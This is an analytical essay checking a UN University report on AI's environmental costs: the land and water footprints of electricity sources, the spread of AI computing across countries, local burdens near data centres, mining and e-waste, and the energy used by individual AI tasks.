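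The estimate is probably too high because it is a simple mean, which gives a tiny power station on a huge reservoir the same weight as a major dam. Suppose one dam floods 100 hectares and generates 1 terawatt-hour (TWh) a year, while another floods 1,000 hectares and generates 0.01 TWh. The mean of their land figures is about 50,000 hectares per TWh, but together they flood only about 1,100 hectares per TWh.

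### Why wind has two land figures

A wind turbine slows the air behind it, so developers place turbines several hundred metres apart. Lovering and colleagues used satellite images to measure the land used by 57 American wind farms. The median was 13 square centimetres per kilowatt-hour when they counted only turbine bases and access roads, and 1,200 when they counted all the land inside each farm's outer boundary. The turbines and roads covered about 1% of the land inside the boundary.

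Onshore wind needs about an eighth of the land coal does if the space between turbines is left out, and 12 times as much as coal if it is included. Aczel and colleagues list onshore wind with bioenergy and hydropower as having a large land footprint, which is right only if that space counts.

How much the land between wind turbines should count depends on how it is used. The Roscoe Wind Farm in Texas covers 1,840 square centimetres per kilowatt-hour, but farmers grow crops and graze cattle between its turbines, according to Our World in Data's *How does the land use of different electricity sources compare?*. Denser wind farms, where electricity is the main use of the land, can take up only 80 square centimetres per kilowatt-hour. Lovering and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of American wind power shares its land with crops or pasture.

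Roads and turbines can break up habitats in the space between turbines, and neighbours may object to the view. More than 35% of proposed wind farms in the western United States met some opposition. The smaller figure, which excludes this space, is still the better one to compare with a reservoir or a coal mine, because nobody can farm either of those. A study that includes the space between turbines should at least include the space between gas wells, which raises the figure for gas from 41 to 190 square centimetres.

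*Methodological and reporting inconsistencies in land-use requirements misguide future renewable energy planning* (Turkovska, Gruber and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 6,421 estimates of how much land wind and solar power need. It found that inconsistent methods and definitions contributed to the spread in estimates for every technology.

### What drives the differences between countries

The percentages in the next table come from Aczel and colleagues, except those marked "~", which are rough estimates made by applying the above figures for each power source to each country's electricity mix.

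| Compared with the world average | Carbon | Water | Land | Main sources of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% below | 43–66% below | a fraction of it | Gas, nuclear, coal |
| Hong Kong | 43% above | 43–66% below | a fraction of it | Gas, coal |
| India | 51% above | ~25% below | ~near average | Coal |
| United Kingdom | ~55% below | ~near average | over 4 times | Gas, wind, nuclear, bioenergy |
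| France | 88–91% below | ~near average | ~near average or lower | Nuclear |
| Sweden | 88–91% below | 110% above | 2–4 times | Hydropower, nuclear, wind |
| Brazil | 77% below | 191% above | nearly 3 times | Hydropower |

The estimates can show direction but not much more. The same method gives a figure for American water use that is half the world average and within the published range, but its figure for Sweden is about a quarter too high.

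Hong Kong and Brazil are the clearest cases of the trade-off. Hong Kong's gas and coal plants emit a lot of carbon but need no reservoirs, while Brazil's dams emit less carbon but use more water and land. Sweden's hydropower has a similar effect, and its grid also has a lot of nuclear power.

The British land figure is the highest that Aczel and colleagues mention, although the country has very little hydropower. Bioenergy supplies about an eighth of Britain's electricity. If all the fuel came from crops, bioenergy alone would add about 725 square centimetres per kilowatt-hour, more than four times the world average. Much of the fuel is wood pellets from North American forests, so much of the land attributed to a data centre near London may be in Louisiana or Mississippi. Some of those pellets are made from sawmill waste, for which the crop figure would be far too high.

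France is the strongest counterexample. Its carbon footprint is about as low as Sweden's, and nuclear plants, which take up hardly any land, supply around two-thirds of its electricity. Most of France's estimated water footprint comes from dams, which supply about an eighth of its electricity.

The American figures also weaken the idea of a general trade-off between carbon and water or land. The United States is below average on all three because it burns more gas than coal and has relatively little hydropower and bioenergy. Its electricity still isn't low-carbon, at about 344 grams per kilowatt-hour, nine times Switzerland's figure.

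### Without hydropower and bioenergy

Cutting carbon emissions from electricity mostly doesn't conflict with saving water, except when the electricity comes from hydropower or bioenergy. EEB's *What is the environmental footprint of each energy technology?* (2021) ranks solar panels and wind turbines among the sources that use the least water, and hydropower as the source that uses the most. Dialogue Earth's *Is there enough land and water to harness renewable energy* argues that energy's water footprint will rise sharply if countries expand bioenergy and hydropower, and will fall only if they rely mainly on solar, wind and geothermal power.

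Two exceptions remain. Replacing a gas plant on a dry river with a nuclear plant can cut carbon but increase water use, because the nuclear plant evaporates more water. Concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to heat a fluid and drive a steam turbine, has a water footprint similar to that of fossil fuels, according to Dialogue Earth. It supplies very little of the world's electricity.

The conflict over land is more persistent. Suppose solar farms produced all of the 945 TWh that Aczel and colleagues project for data centres in 2030. The table's figures give these footprints:

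- **Carbon:** 45 million tonnes instead of 399 million, or 89% less.
- **Water:** about 0.3 trillion litres instead of 9.3 trillion, or 97% less.
- **Land:** 18,900 square kilometres instead of 14,500, or 30% more.

This is a simplification, because data centres also run at night, when they would need batteries or other power stations. Even so, it would be a much easier choice for a planner than switching from coal to crops.

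Land use can still be a serious local concern. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 0.88 TWh. Generating that much would take about 1,750 hectares of solar farms, far more than the area of the data centre's roof. Wind turbines and their roads would cover about 114 hectares within a wind farm of 10,500 hectares. A nuclear plant would need six hectares, and energy crops about 51,000.

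Critics of nuclear power object that such figures leave out accidents. Chatham House puts the exclusion zones at almost 480,000 hectares around Chernobyl and 31,000 at Fukushima. Spread over all the nuclear electricity generated up to the time of Lovering and colleagues' study, that land would add about six hectares per terawatt-hour. This would nearly double nuclear's land footprint, but it would still be the smallest in the table.

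Developers can reduce the land that solar takes by putting panels on roofs, car parks, reservoirs or farmland. Lovering and colleagues cite an estimate that American rooftops could hold enough panels to meet 38% of the country's demand, though this is the technical limit and the economic potential is lower. Many developers choose open land instead. More of California's large solar plants stand in natural habitats, such as scrubland, than on any other type of land.

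Experts disagree about how low-carbon electricity would affect land use worldwide. An earlier UN panel's *Summary for Policy Makers* found that other environmental damage from renewables was 3 to 10 times lower than from fossil fuels. It also found that land use would stabilise or decline in a low-carbon scenario in which electricity generation doubled. Lovering and colleagues applied their figures to ten energy scenarios, nearly all low-carbon, and found that electricity would need another 30 to 80 million hectares, not counting the space between turbines. The increase should be taken seriously because their figures come from working power stations, but using mean values for dams probably exaggerates it.

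### Kappel's objections

David Kappel, one of the German researchers Glismann quoted, complained that the UNU-INWEH report doesn't discuss solar power at all, although solar does very well on most measures and has grown especially fast. He is nearly right, since outside the charts the report mentions solar only in a photo caption about a data centre cluster in a windy, sunny part of China. This is the report's most serious omission about trade-offs, because solar is the easiest counterexample to its warning about water.

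Kappel also said that the report stresses the land used by renewables and largely ignores the land used by fossil fuels. The report's definition of the land footprint includes fuel extraction, so the totals probably cover mines and wells, but the text gives no figures for them. In California alone, oil and gas infrastructure occupies at least 670,000 hectares, according to Chatham House. Solar farms on that much land would generate about 335 TWh a year, nearly as much as the 378 TWh that AI is projected to use in 2030. This comparison covers only land area, however, because most of California's oil fuels vehicles rather than power plants.

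His remaining objection, that the electricity mix dates from 2015, looks mistaken. The report's chart of world electricity supply cites 2025 data from Ember, an energy research group. The chart of national mixes is undated, but the report's carbon figure for American electricity, 344 grams per kilowatt-hour, fits the recent mix and not the 2015 one. In 2015, coal and gas each supplied about a third of American electricity, and at the IPCC's values they would have contributed about 430 grams. By 2025, coal's share had fallen to about 17% and gas's had risen to about 40%, which puts their contribution at 335 grams.

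Kappel may have been thinking of the older studies behind the footprint factors, since outdated values for solar or wind could overstate the land or water that a modern plant needs.

### Whether buying clean power adds any

Madani's complaint to Borenstein, that data centres buying clean electricity leave other users with dirtier power, depends on what the purchases pay for.

Suppose a grid gets 10 TWh a year from wind and 10 TWh from gas, and a new data centre needs 2 TWh. If its operator signs a contract with an existing wind farm, wind still supplies 10 TWh and the gas plants have to generate 12. The operator can report that it runs on wind, while everyone else's electricity goes from 50% gas to 60%. Madani's objection is correct in this case.

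Companies also sign contracts for wind and solar farms that haven't been built yet, and banks lend more readily to a project with a guaranteed buyer for 10 or 15 years. If the operator's contract leads to a new 2 TWh wind farm, the gas plants still generate 10 TWh and other customers' supply gets no dirtier.

But if the developer would have built that wind farm anyway, gas generation would have fallen to 8 TWh without the data centre. With the data centre it stays at 10 TWh, so the data centre causes 2 TWh of extra gas generation, just as it did under the contract with the old wind farm. Buying from a new wind farm therefore doesn't prove that the purchase added any wind power. It is more likely to have done so if the developer had failed to find other buyers, and less likely if the project already had a subsidy or several interested customers.

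A solar farm can generate as much electricity over a year as a data centre uses, but it produces far more than the data centre needs at noon and nothing at night, when other power stations have to supply the electricity. A company could make a stronger claim to run on clean electricity by matching its use with clean generation hour by hour.

Nobody has established how many of data centres' electricity purchases add supply. Greenpeace in Germany wants AI companies to help expand renewables in line with their growth, which would address Madani's concern if the expansion went beyond what developers already planned. Öko-Institut's *Klimakluft Rechenzentren* holds operators partly responsible for their emissions because they knowingly build data centres where electricity is especially dirty.

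Guterres called for every data centre to run on renewable electricity by 2030, according to AInauten News' *UN's renewable-powered AI goal meets physical reality* (2026). His call is in tension with the report's doubts about renewables. Aczel and colleagues had questioned the assumption that data centres on renewable power are "green", "clean" or "sustainable".

Both positions make sense if the electricity comes from new solar and wind farms, which would cut carbon and water use but take up some land. A company could also meet the target by buying power from an old dam or a plant that burns wood pellets, which would bring the problems that Aczel and colleagues describe. The target excludes nuclear power because uranium is not renewable, even though nuclear has the smallest land footprint of any source in the table.

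Generating 945 TWh a year would take roughly 540 to 720 gigawatts of solar capacity, about as much as the world now installs annually. Manufacturers could supply the panels by 2030. It would be harder to store enough power for the night and to build these solar farms in addition to those that other users already need to replace coal and gas.

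## Where the costs fall and where the benefits go

Aczel and colleagues argue that AI's environmental costs fall on some places while its benefits go to others. The press put this more strongly. In the headline of Hale (2026), *'Some places carry the costs and other places capture the benefits'*, the UN warns that AI is "making the rich richer". The argument combines three separate inequalities. A few countries have most of the world's AI computing. Within a host country, people near a data centre share their grid, water and air with it, while its customers may live anywhere. The supply chain starts with mining and ends with scrap, often in places without data centres.

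### Which countries have the computing

Aczel and colleagues write that only 32 countries (16%) host data centres specialised for AI, and that 90% of the capacity is in the United States and China. Elsewhere, they write that the two countries have "over 90%" of the facilities. UN News repeated the capacity figure.

The cited source, a June 2025 New York Times article reprinted in the NZ Herald, instead says that American and Chinese companies *operate* more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. An American company can operate a data centre in Malaysia, so this figure doesn't show where the data centres are.

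The newspaper relied mainly on a University of Oxford study, *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"). In it, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish the country where a data centre stands from the nationality of its owner and its chipmaker. They searched the websites of nine large cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, and found 132 hubs with AI chips at the end of 2024. American companies operated 87 of these, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, so American and Chinese companies together operated 95%.

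The study found 26 hubs in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The United States and China together therefore hosted only 36% of the hubs. American companies ran 63 hubs abroad, more than twice the number in the United States.

But the study counts hubs, not computing power, so a small hub counts as much as a huge one. It also leaves out data centres that companies build for their own use. It covers only nine providers, all American, Chinese or European, which together have about 70% of the world market, so a local provider in India or Japan couldn't appear. Aczel and colleagues date the figures to late 2025, but the researchers collected them a year earlier. ITPro gives 33 countries instead of 32, nine of which had only hardware suited to inference.

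Estimates of computing power are much closer to the report's claim. In a 2025 dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, the United States had 75% of AI supercomputer performance and China had 15%. Together that is 90%, but the dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world total. Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

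| Measure | United States | China | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud AI hubs by location, end of 2024 | 20% | 17% | 36% |
| Cloud AI hubs by operator's nationality, end of 2024 | 66% | 30% | 95% |
| AI supercomputer performance by location, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 90% |
| AI computing power added since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% | about 82% |

Aczel and colleagues misread their source but ended up fairly close to the truth. About four-fifths of AI computing power is in the United States and China, with far more in the United States.

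This concentration is also growing. The United States received 78% of new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("US takes over 70% of global AI computing power, widening its lead over China"). The report also says that nearly half of the world's data centres are in the United States, but that measure counts more than 4,000 sites of every size and purpose, so it understates the country's share of AI. Epoch AI estimated that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

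Most other countries have very little computing capacity. Middle-income countries other than China and India have 48% of the world's people but 1% of the capacity of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, according to the World Bank. In South America only Brazil hosts any of the cloud hubs in the Oxford study, and in Africa only South Africa does.

People elsewhere can rent computing power from abroad, but it can be slow and expensive. Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a language model for African languages, uses data centres outside Africa. Its staff cram their work into the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and data moves faster. Nicolás Wolovick, a computer scientist at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, said his top students regularly leave for countries where they can use better chips.

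These disadvantages are real, but they aren't environmental. If most AI computing is in the United States, most of its electricity use and local pollution are there too. Aczel and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that countries with limited digital infrastructure "experience few local environmental impacts from AI operations" but lose out on access to computing, services and innovation.

### What neighbours pay and what they get

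Aczel and colleagues expect host countries as a whole to gain jobs, tax revenue and security, while people near the data centres face water stress, pressure on land and air pollution. They mention several local cases, for which the evidence is uneven.

Ireland is the best-documented case. Data centres used 22% of its metered electricity in 2024, up from 21% in 2023, according to the Central Statistics Office. EirGrid, the national grid operator, had already paused new data centre connections around Dublin until 2028, and in December 2025 the energy regulator set conditions for connecting new ones. The burden here is limited grid capacity, which affects anyone in the region who needs a new connection or pays for the network.

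The water cases are weaker. Google's permit in Mesa, Arizona, allows it to use up to 5.5 million cubic metres a year, but doesn't show how much it actually uses. The limit matches the four million gallons a day that the city agreed to supply if Google built the whole site. When construction began in 2023, Google said it would cool the data centre with air, which uses far less water. Aczel and colleagues compare the permitted amount with the basic needs of 753,000 people in Sub-Saharan Africa. At about 400 litres each a day, a more realistic figure for home use in Arizona, the same water would supply about 38,000 of Mesa's roughly half a million people.

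Microsoft used 84 million litres of water in Middenmeer, in the Netherlands, in 2021, four to seven times the earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million. That much water would irrigate only about 17 hectares to a depth of 500 millimetres. The farmers who objected had a stronger complaint about the estimates than about the volume, because a community can't judge a project from figures that inaccurate.

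The remaining two cases involve droughts. In Querétaro, a centre of Mexico's data centre industry, Aczel and colleagues show a satellite image of a shrunken reservoir and write that data centres are adding to the pressure on water supplies, but they don't say how much water the data centres use. In Uruguay, they describe protests in May 2023, when drought had made Montevideo's tap water too salty to drink safely. Google was planning a data centre there but had not yet built it, so it can't have contributed to the shortage. The original design would have used about 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day. Google later switched to air cooling and started construction in 2024.

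Changes like those in Mesa and Uruguay reduce the demand for local water but usually increase electricity use, and they may not satisfy opponents. In *Improving “water efficiency” of data centres is a red herring* (Water Alternatives), Sameer Shah argues that disputes over water often stand in for objections to the wider changes that data centres bring, including inequality and effects on public health. He thinks more efficient cooling could help companies build faster without answering those objections. That is plausible, but the amount of water a data centre uses still matters in itself where a town's wells are running low.

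Data centres affect many more people through electricity bills than through their use of cooling water. PJM, which operates the grid for 13 American states and Washington, DC, holds auctions that pay power stations to be available when demand peaks. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost for 2025–26, about 63%, to existing and expected data centres. Spread evenly over the region's 67 million people, this would be about $140 each, although businesses pay a good part of it.

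But data centres don't always raise bills. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that American states with growing electricity demand had tended to have smaller price rises over the previous five years. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so extra sales can lower the price per kilowatt-hour when there is spare capacity. Once supply is tight, as in PJM's auctions, a new data centre pushes prices up for everyone.

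Air pollution is the clearest example of a harm that affects people who live near a data centre but not chatbot users elsewhere. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, ran gas turbines beside its data centre for months before the county gave it a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and the nearest neighbourhoods are mostly Black and already had heavy industry. OpenAI's $60 billion site in Texas also has its own gas plant.

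Data centres benefit their neighbours mostly through taxes, because they employ few people once built. Virginia's legislative audit commission reported in December 2024 that a typical one needs about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction and about 50 afterwards. In five localities with established data centres, the centres provided between less than 1% and 31% of local revenue. The state gave up $928 million in sales tax in the 2023 financial year to attract the industry.

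A county that gets nearly a third of its revenue from data centres can spend more on schools or charge homeowners less, so its residents may well benefit overall. But customers across the grid share the cost of new power stations and transmission lines, so someone two counties away can pay a higher bill and get none of the tax revenue. This unfairness is easy to miss when comparing whole countries, or a data centre with the houses next to it.

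### Mines and waste

AI hardware contains copper, gallium, cobalt and rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets and electronics. Aczel and colleagues write that companies often mine such materials in places with weak environmental protection. (They also wrongly call lithium and cobalt rare earths at one point.) Their examples include small-scale copper miners in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, who work in unsafe conditions and receive little of the money that technology companies make.

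The harm from mining is well established, but AI's share of it is much less certain. The study Aczel and colleagues cite is about lithium in northern Argentina, and most lithium goes into car batteries. The IEA's *Energy and AI* projects that data centres' demand for copper and silicon in 2030 will equal only about 2% of current world demand, but that their demand for gallium will exceed 10% of current supply. AI therefore bears more of the responsibility for gallium refineries than for a copper mine in the Congo, where its share is small.

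The mining does not divide simply between rich and poor countries either. China has some 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires (Ruberry, 2026, *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*) and refines nearly all of the world's gallium. Much of the pollution from these materials thus falls on a leading AI power. The villagers beside a Chinese refinery may gain as little from AI as the Congolese miners do, but the Chinese government gains a great deal, including leverage over American chipmakers.

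Production and profits are often in different countries along the rest of the chain too. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records where the work takes place and where the companies have their headquarters. Swiss companies are linked to nine elements, but the work for only one of them takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts the work for four, including chip assembly and testing, while Vietnamese companies are linked to one. These counts suggest a way to test the argument by comparing where the damage occurs at each step with where the profits go, though the counts themselves don't measure pollution or profit.

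The report gives no source for its figure of up to 2.5 million tonnes of e-waste a year by 2030, and the figure needs more caution than it usually gets. It almost certainly comes from a 2024 study in *Nature Computational Science* by Peng Wang, Asaf Tzachor and colleagues. They estimated that servers for generative AI produced about 2,600 tonnes of e-waste in 2023 and would produce between 0.4 million and 2.5 million tonnes in 2030, depending on how quickly companies adopt the technology.

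The 2.5 million tonnes comes from the fastest-growth scenario, and the slowest gives less than a sixth as much. Since AI has grown faster than most people expected in 2024, the upper part of the range may now be more likely. Wang and colleagues found that using servers for longer, reusing their parts and recycling them better could cut the waste by 16 to 86%. Even 2.5 million tonnes would be about 4% of the 62 million tonnes of e-waste the world produced in 2022.

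UN News added that much of this waste is likely to end up in lower-income countries that can't dispose of it safely. That has happened with a lot of old electronics, but Aczel and colleagues give no figure for how much AI hardware is exported as waste. Their photograph of unsafe recycling is from Guiyu, in China. Data centre operators replace servers in large batches and know where each one is, so they could publish what happens to discarded servers far more easily than a phone manufacturer could for old phones.

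### Whether the burden moves from rich countries to poor ones

The Mail & Guardian article *AI's hidden environmental cost* (2026), which covers the report, says that some states capture AI's benefits "while others absorb many of its material costs". UN News's coverage also says that some countries bear the environmental costs without sharing in the benefits.

The electricity footprints don't support this. They are largest where the data centres are, and 72% of recent AI computing power is in one of the world's richest countries.

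Carbon emissions provide a better argument, because they warm the whole planet and poorer countries generally have less money to protect themselves from heat and floods. Poorer countries also use AI less. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in which the poorest countries' usage scores are a tenth of those in high-income countries. So people who rarely use AI bear some of the harm from those who use it heavily, and this would be true even if every data centre were in a rich country. AI's share of that harm is small, since it produced about 0.1% of energy-related emissions in 2025 on the report's figures.

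A transfer can also happen when companies build data centres in one country to serve customers in others. American and Chinese companies have done this in Malaysia, one of the 20 largest hubs in the report. Singapore, which is much richer, stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022, and many developers built across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor instead. Johor's grid and rivers now supply data centres with users well beyond Malaysia. Researchers would need to know where each data centre's users live to measure how common this is, but operators rarely disclose that information.

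The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the American lead in computing as fragile because of constraints at home, including grid capacity and permits. If opposition in American towns delays enough projects, companies will have more reason to build data centers in countries where permits are quicker and residents have less say.

The strongest evidence for the report's argument about justice comes from mining, the climate and individual communities, several of them in rich countries. The phrase "local costs, distant benefits" describes Ireland and Memphis better than it describes most of Africa.

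### Governments that want more data centres

Many governments worry more about having too few data centres than too many. India subsidises computing for its companies and researchers. Brazil has pledged $4 billion for AI projects, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva asked why his country should wait for AI from abroad: "why not have our own?" Lacina Koné, head of Smart Africa, which coordinates digital policy across the continent, said Africa would make a deal with anyone who could provide the chips.

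Their case is about both growth and dependence. A country without its own computing has to accept foreign prices and politics. Kenya's president went to a state dinner at the White House in 2024, but several months later the American government left Kenya off a list of countries with open access to advanced chips. Lehdonvirta compares the influence of countries that control computing to that of oil producers.

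Aczel and colleagues want more computing capacity in the regions that lack it, but this aim conflicts with their concern about local burdens. Hawkins and colleagues point out that attracting data centres makes a country's supply of computing more secure but also increases the country's use of energy, water and land. If Brazil builds the data centres it wants, more of AI's footprint will fall on Brazil, where generating electricity uses a lot of water and land.

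Nobody has shown that this would be a bad deal for Brazil, and its government is entitled to make it. The deal is worse when a foreign company owns the data centre, because much of the profit and the control over access go abroad while the data centre still uses local power and water. Grant Oosterwyk, an information systems researcher at the University of Cape Town, told the Mail & Guardian that ownership and control are becoming as important as technical capability. He warns that relying on foreign-owned infrastructure weakens national control over data, and that large data centres can strain surrounding communities while bringing them little benefit.

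Domestic ownership is expensive. Cassava, a company founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, planned to spend up to $500 million on five data centres across Africa and expected them to meet only 10 to 20% of the region's demand for AI computing. It still had to buy its chips from Nvidia, the American company that makes most of them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, pointed to the more basic obstacle that many places in Africa lack reliable electricity. A data centre there could take power that homes and businesses need, or its large, steady demand could persuade investors to pay for a new power station.

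Some countries may do better not to spend their money on AI infrastructure. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argue that for a country behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than owning the infrastructure. A health ministry that rents foreign computing to read X-rays benefits this year, while most of the local environmental damage falls on the host country. But the ministry has to trust the foreign provider, and the provider's government, to keep the service running.

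## Whether efficiency and careful use can reduce the total

AI's electricity use depends on how much energy each task takes and how many tasks people run. Aczel and colleagues want to reduce both, through more efficient models and more careful use. Their estimates of the energy used by a single task vary by a factor of about 200,000. Checking whether an email is spam takes about 0.002 watt-hours (Wh), a ChatGPT prompt 0.42 Wh, a typical image 2.9 Wh, and a demanding video clip 415 Wh, or as much as about 1,000 prompts.

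### Checking the energy of single tasks

The 0.42 Wh figure comes from *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI doesn't publish measurements, so the researchers used public data on the speed of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, to calculate how long it took to answer. They multiplied that time by the estimated power of the servers, assuming that each server handled eight requests at once. The figure is for a prompt of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and an answer of 300. For 1,000 tokens each way, the estimate is 1.2 Wh.

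Google's researchers measured the company's own servers directly and put the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot at 0.24 Wh in May 2025, according to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025). AI chips used 0.14 Wh of that, other server parts 0.06, idle backup machines about 0.02, and the building's cooling and power losses about 0.02. A narrower method that other studies use would have given 0.10 Wh.

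*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) gives a modelled median of 0.31 Wh for large models running on busy servers. The researchers all work for Microsoft, which sells AI services, but the other figures they cite are similar: 0.34 Wh from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who gave no method, and 0.21 Wh from the ML.ENERGY benchmark, which measured a large open model on real hardware. Aczel and colleagues call 0.42 Wh "conservative", but it is the highest of these estimates.

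The widest comparison is *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates. Bahi adjusted them to cover the same equipment and took a median for each kind of task.

| Task | Aczel and colleagues | Bahi, median | Bahi, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 0.002 Wh | 0.0023 Wh | 0.0011–0.0034 Wh |
| Short chat answer | 0.42 Wh | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh |
| Image | 2.9 Wh | 1.2 Wh | 0.63–13 Wh |
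| Answer from a reasoning model | not given separately | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 Wh |
| Short video | 90 or 415 Wh | 124 Wh | 4.3–944 Wh |
| Task given to a coding agent | not given | 150 Wh | 60–290 Wh |

Gröger, as Glismann reported, objects to scaling up single case studies to billions of uses. For short chat answers, this objection is now weaker than it sounds, because five estimates in the table for mainstream chatbots all fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. But answer length still matters. If a fifth of ChatGPT's prompts were of the 1,000-token kind, as Jegham and colleagues assumed in their annual estimate, 2.5 billion prompts a day would use about 530 GWh a year, instead of 383 GWh if all were short.

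Gröger is right about images. The 2.9 Wh figure is an average from a 2024 study of open models. Under Bahi's range, generating 300 million images a day would use about 70 to 1,400 GWh of electricity a year, but Aczel and colleagues give a single figure of 318 GWh.

### Why video takes so much energy

The video figures come from *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, in which Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025) ran seven open models on one Nvidia H100 chip. Most video models start with random noise and refine the whole clip over dozens of steps. At each step, the model divides the clip into small patches, each covering a few frames, and compares every patch with every other.

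With 10 patches there are 100 comparisons, and with 20 there are 400. A clip with twice as many frames has about twice as many patches, so it needs about four times as many comparisons. Doubling both the width and the height gives four times as many patches and 16 times as many comparisons. Doubling the number of steps only doubles the energy, because the model repeats the same work at each step.

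For WAN2.1, one of the models in the study, the number of patches is:

*patches = (1 + frames ÷ 4) × (height ÷ 16) × (width ÷ 16)*

A clip of 81 frames at 720 by 1,280 pixels has 21.25 × 45 × 80 = 76,500 patches. Cutting it to 40 frames leaves 39,600 patches and reduces the number of comparisons between them to 27% of the original. Aczel and colleagues therefore write that halving the frames cuts the energy to about a quarter.

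The real saving is a little smaller, because some of the model's work grows only in proportion to the number of patches. Comparisons make up about 84% of the computing for the full clip, according to the formulas that Delavande and colleagues give for the smaller version of WAN2.1. The 40-frame version would therefore need about 31% of the full clip's energy. Halving the full clip's width and height would reduce its energy to about 9%, compared with the sixteenth, or 6%, given by Aczel and colleagues. Their advice to offer shorter clips at lower resolution is still sound.

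They describe the clips less accurately, calling the 415 Wh clip long and the 90 Wh clip short. Both clips had the same resolution and lasted 5.4 seconds, but they came from different models. The model that made the 415 Wh clip had 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the other had 1.3 billion. Another open model, LTX-Video, made a five-second clip at lower resolution for 3.7 Wh, little more than Aczel and colleagues' figure for an image.

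The 415 Wh figure is a real measurement, but it is a poor guide to how much energy commercial video services use. The software Delavande and colleagues tested lacked two improvements that could roughly halve its energy use, and no provider has published measurements for its own video model.

### Reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each extra token uses energy. Oviedo and colleagues estimated that a response of about 5,000 tokens uses 3.9 Wh, 13 times as much as an ordinary one. The ML.ENERGY benchmark measured about 7.5 Wh for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, on newer chips, with answers averaging 11,000 tokens. Jegham and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's o3 uses 7 Wh for a short prompt and 39 Wh for a long one.

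Agents can use far more, because they call a model repeatedly and each call includes the work so far. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which the median request contained 68,000 tokens of context and produced 247 tokens of output. Servers had already processed about 63,000 of the input tokens and could reuse the stored (cached) results, which takes much less energy than processing the tokens again.

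A software developer's blog post, *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026), shows how to turn such counts into energy. Couch estimated 390 Wh per million new input tokens, 39 Wh per million cached tokens and 1,950 Wh per million output tokens. At those rates, the median Copilot request would use:

- **New input:** 5,000 tokens, or 1.95 Wh
- **Cached input:** 63,000 tokens, or 2.46 Wh
- **Output:** 247 tokens, or 0.48 Wh

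That makes 4.9 Wh for one request, and a task can take dozens of requests. Without the cache, each would use about 27 Wh.

The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather applied several such methods to his own records in *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink. Over eight weeks in 2026, he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and used about 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per prompt. Of the 3.2 billion tokens, 96% were cached text that the agent reread and only 0.4% were output.

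His estimate could be wrong by a factor of two either way, mainly because no company discloses how much energy rereading takes. Hausfather is also a heavy user. His median session used about 600 Wh, compared with 41 Wh for Couch's. *AgentStop* (2026) reports that a much smaller model wasted only about 3 Wh on each coding task it failed, even though a task could take 50 to 60 calls. Agent tasks therefore vary too much in energy use for anyone to estimate the global total from a single figure.

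### Training, and the claim that inference takes 80 to 90%

Aczel and colleagues put the electricity used for training at 1.287 GWh for GPT-3, 50 to 70 GWh for GPT-4 and about 100 GWh for GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure is extrapolated from the two earlier models. At 0.42 Wh each, ChatGPT's prompts would use 100 GWh in about 95 days.

The UN University report claims that inference takes 80 to 90% of AI's energy, citing Jegham and colleagues. But they gave only an upper limit for a single model, writing that inference can take "up to 90%" of its lifetime energy use, and they were citing older work.

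A model's lifetime total also leaves out much of its development. For three developers, including OpenAI, the final training runs took less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from Epoch AI. The rest went to experiments, dead ends and models the companies never released.

Suppose a model takes 100 GWh to train and 900 GWh to run until its developer retires it. Inference is 90% of that total. If the developer also spent 300 GWh on experiments, inference's share falls to 69%. Inference may well use most of AI's electricity, but the evidence that Aczel and colleagues cite doesn't establish that its share is 80 to 90%.

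### What the examples leave unexplained

ChatGPT's prompts and AI images together account for about 0.7 TWh of the 93 TWh that Aczel and colleagues attribute to AI in 2025. For video, they imagine 25 million clips a day in the near future, which would use 0.8 TWh a year if every clip took 90 Wh, or 1.4 TWh if a fifth of them took 415 Wh instead. With the higher video figure, all three uses would use 2.1 TWh, equal to 2.3% of AI's 2025 total.

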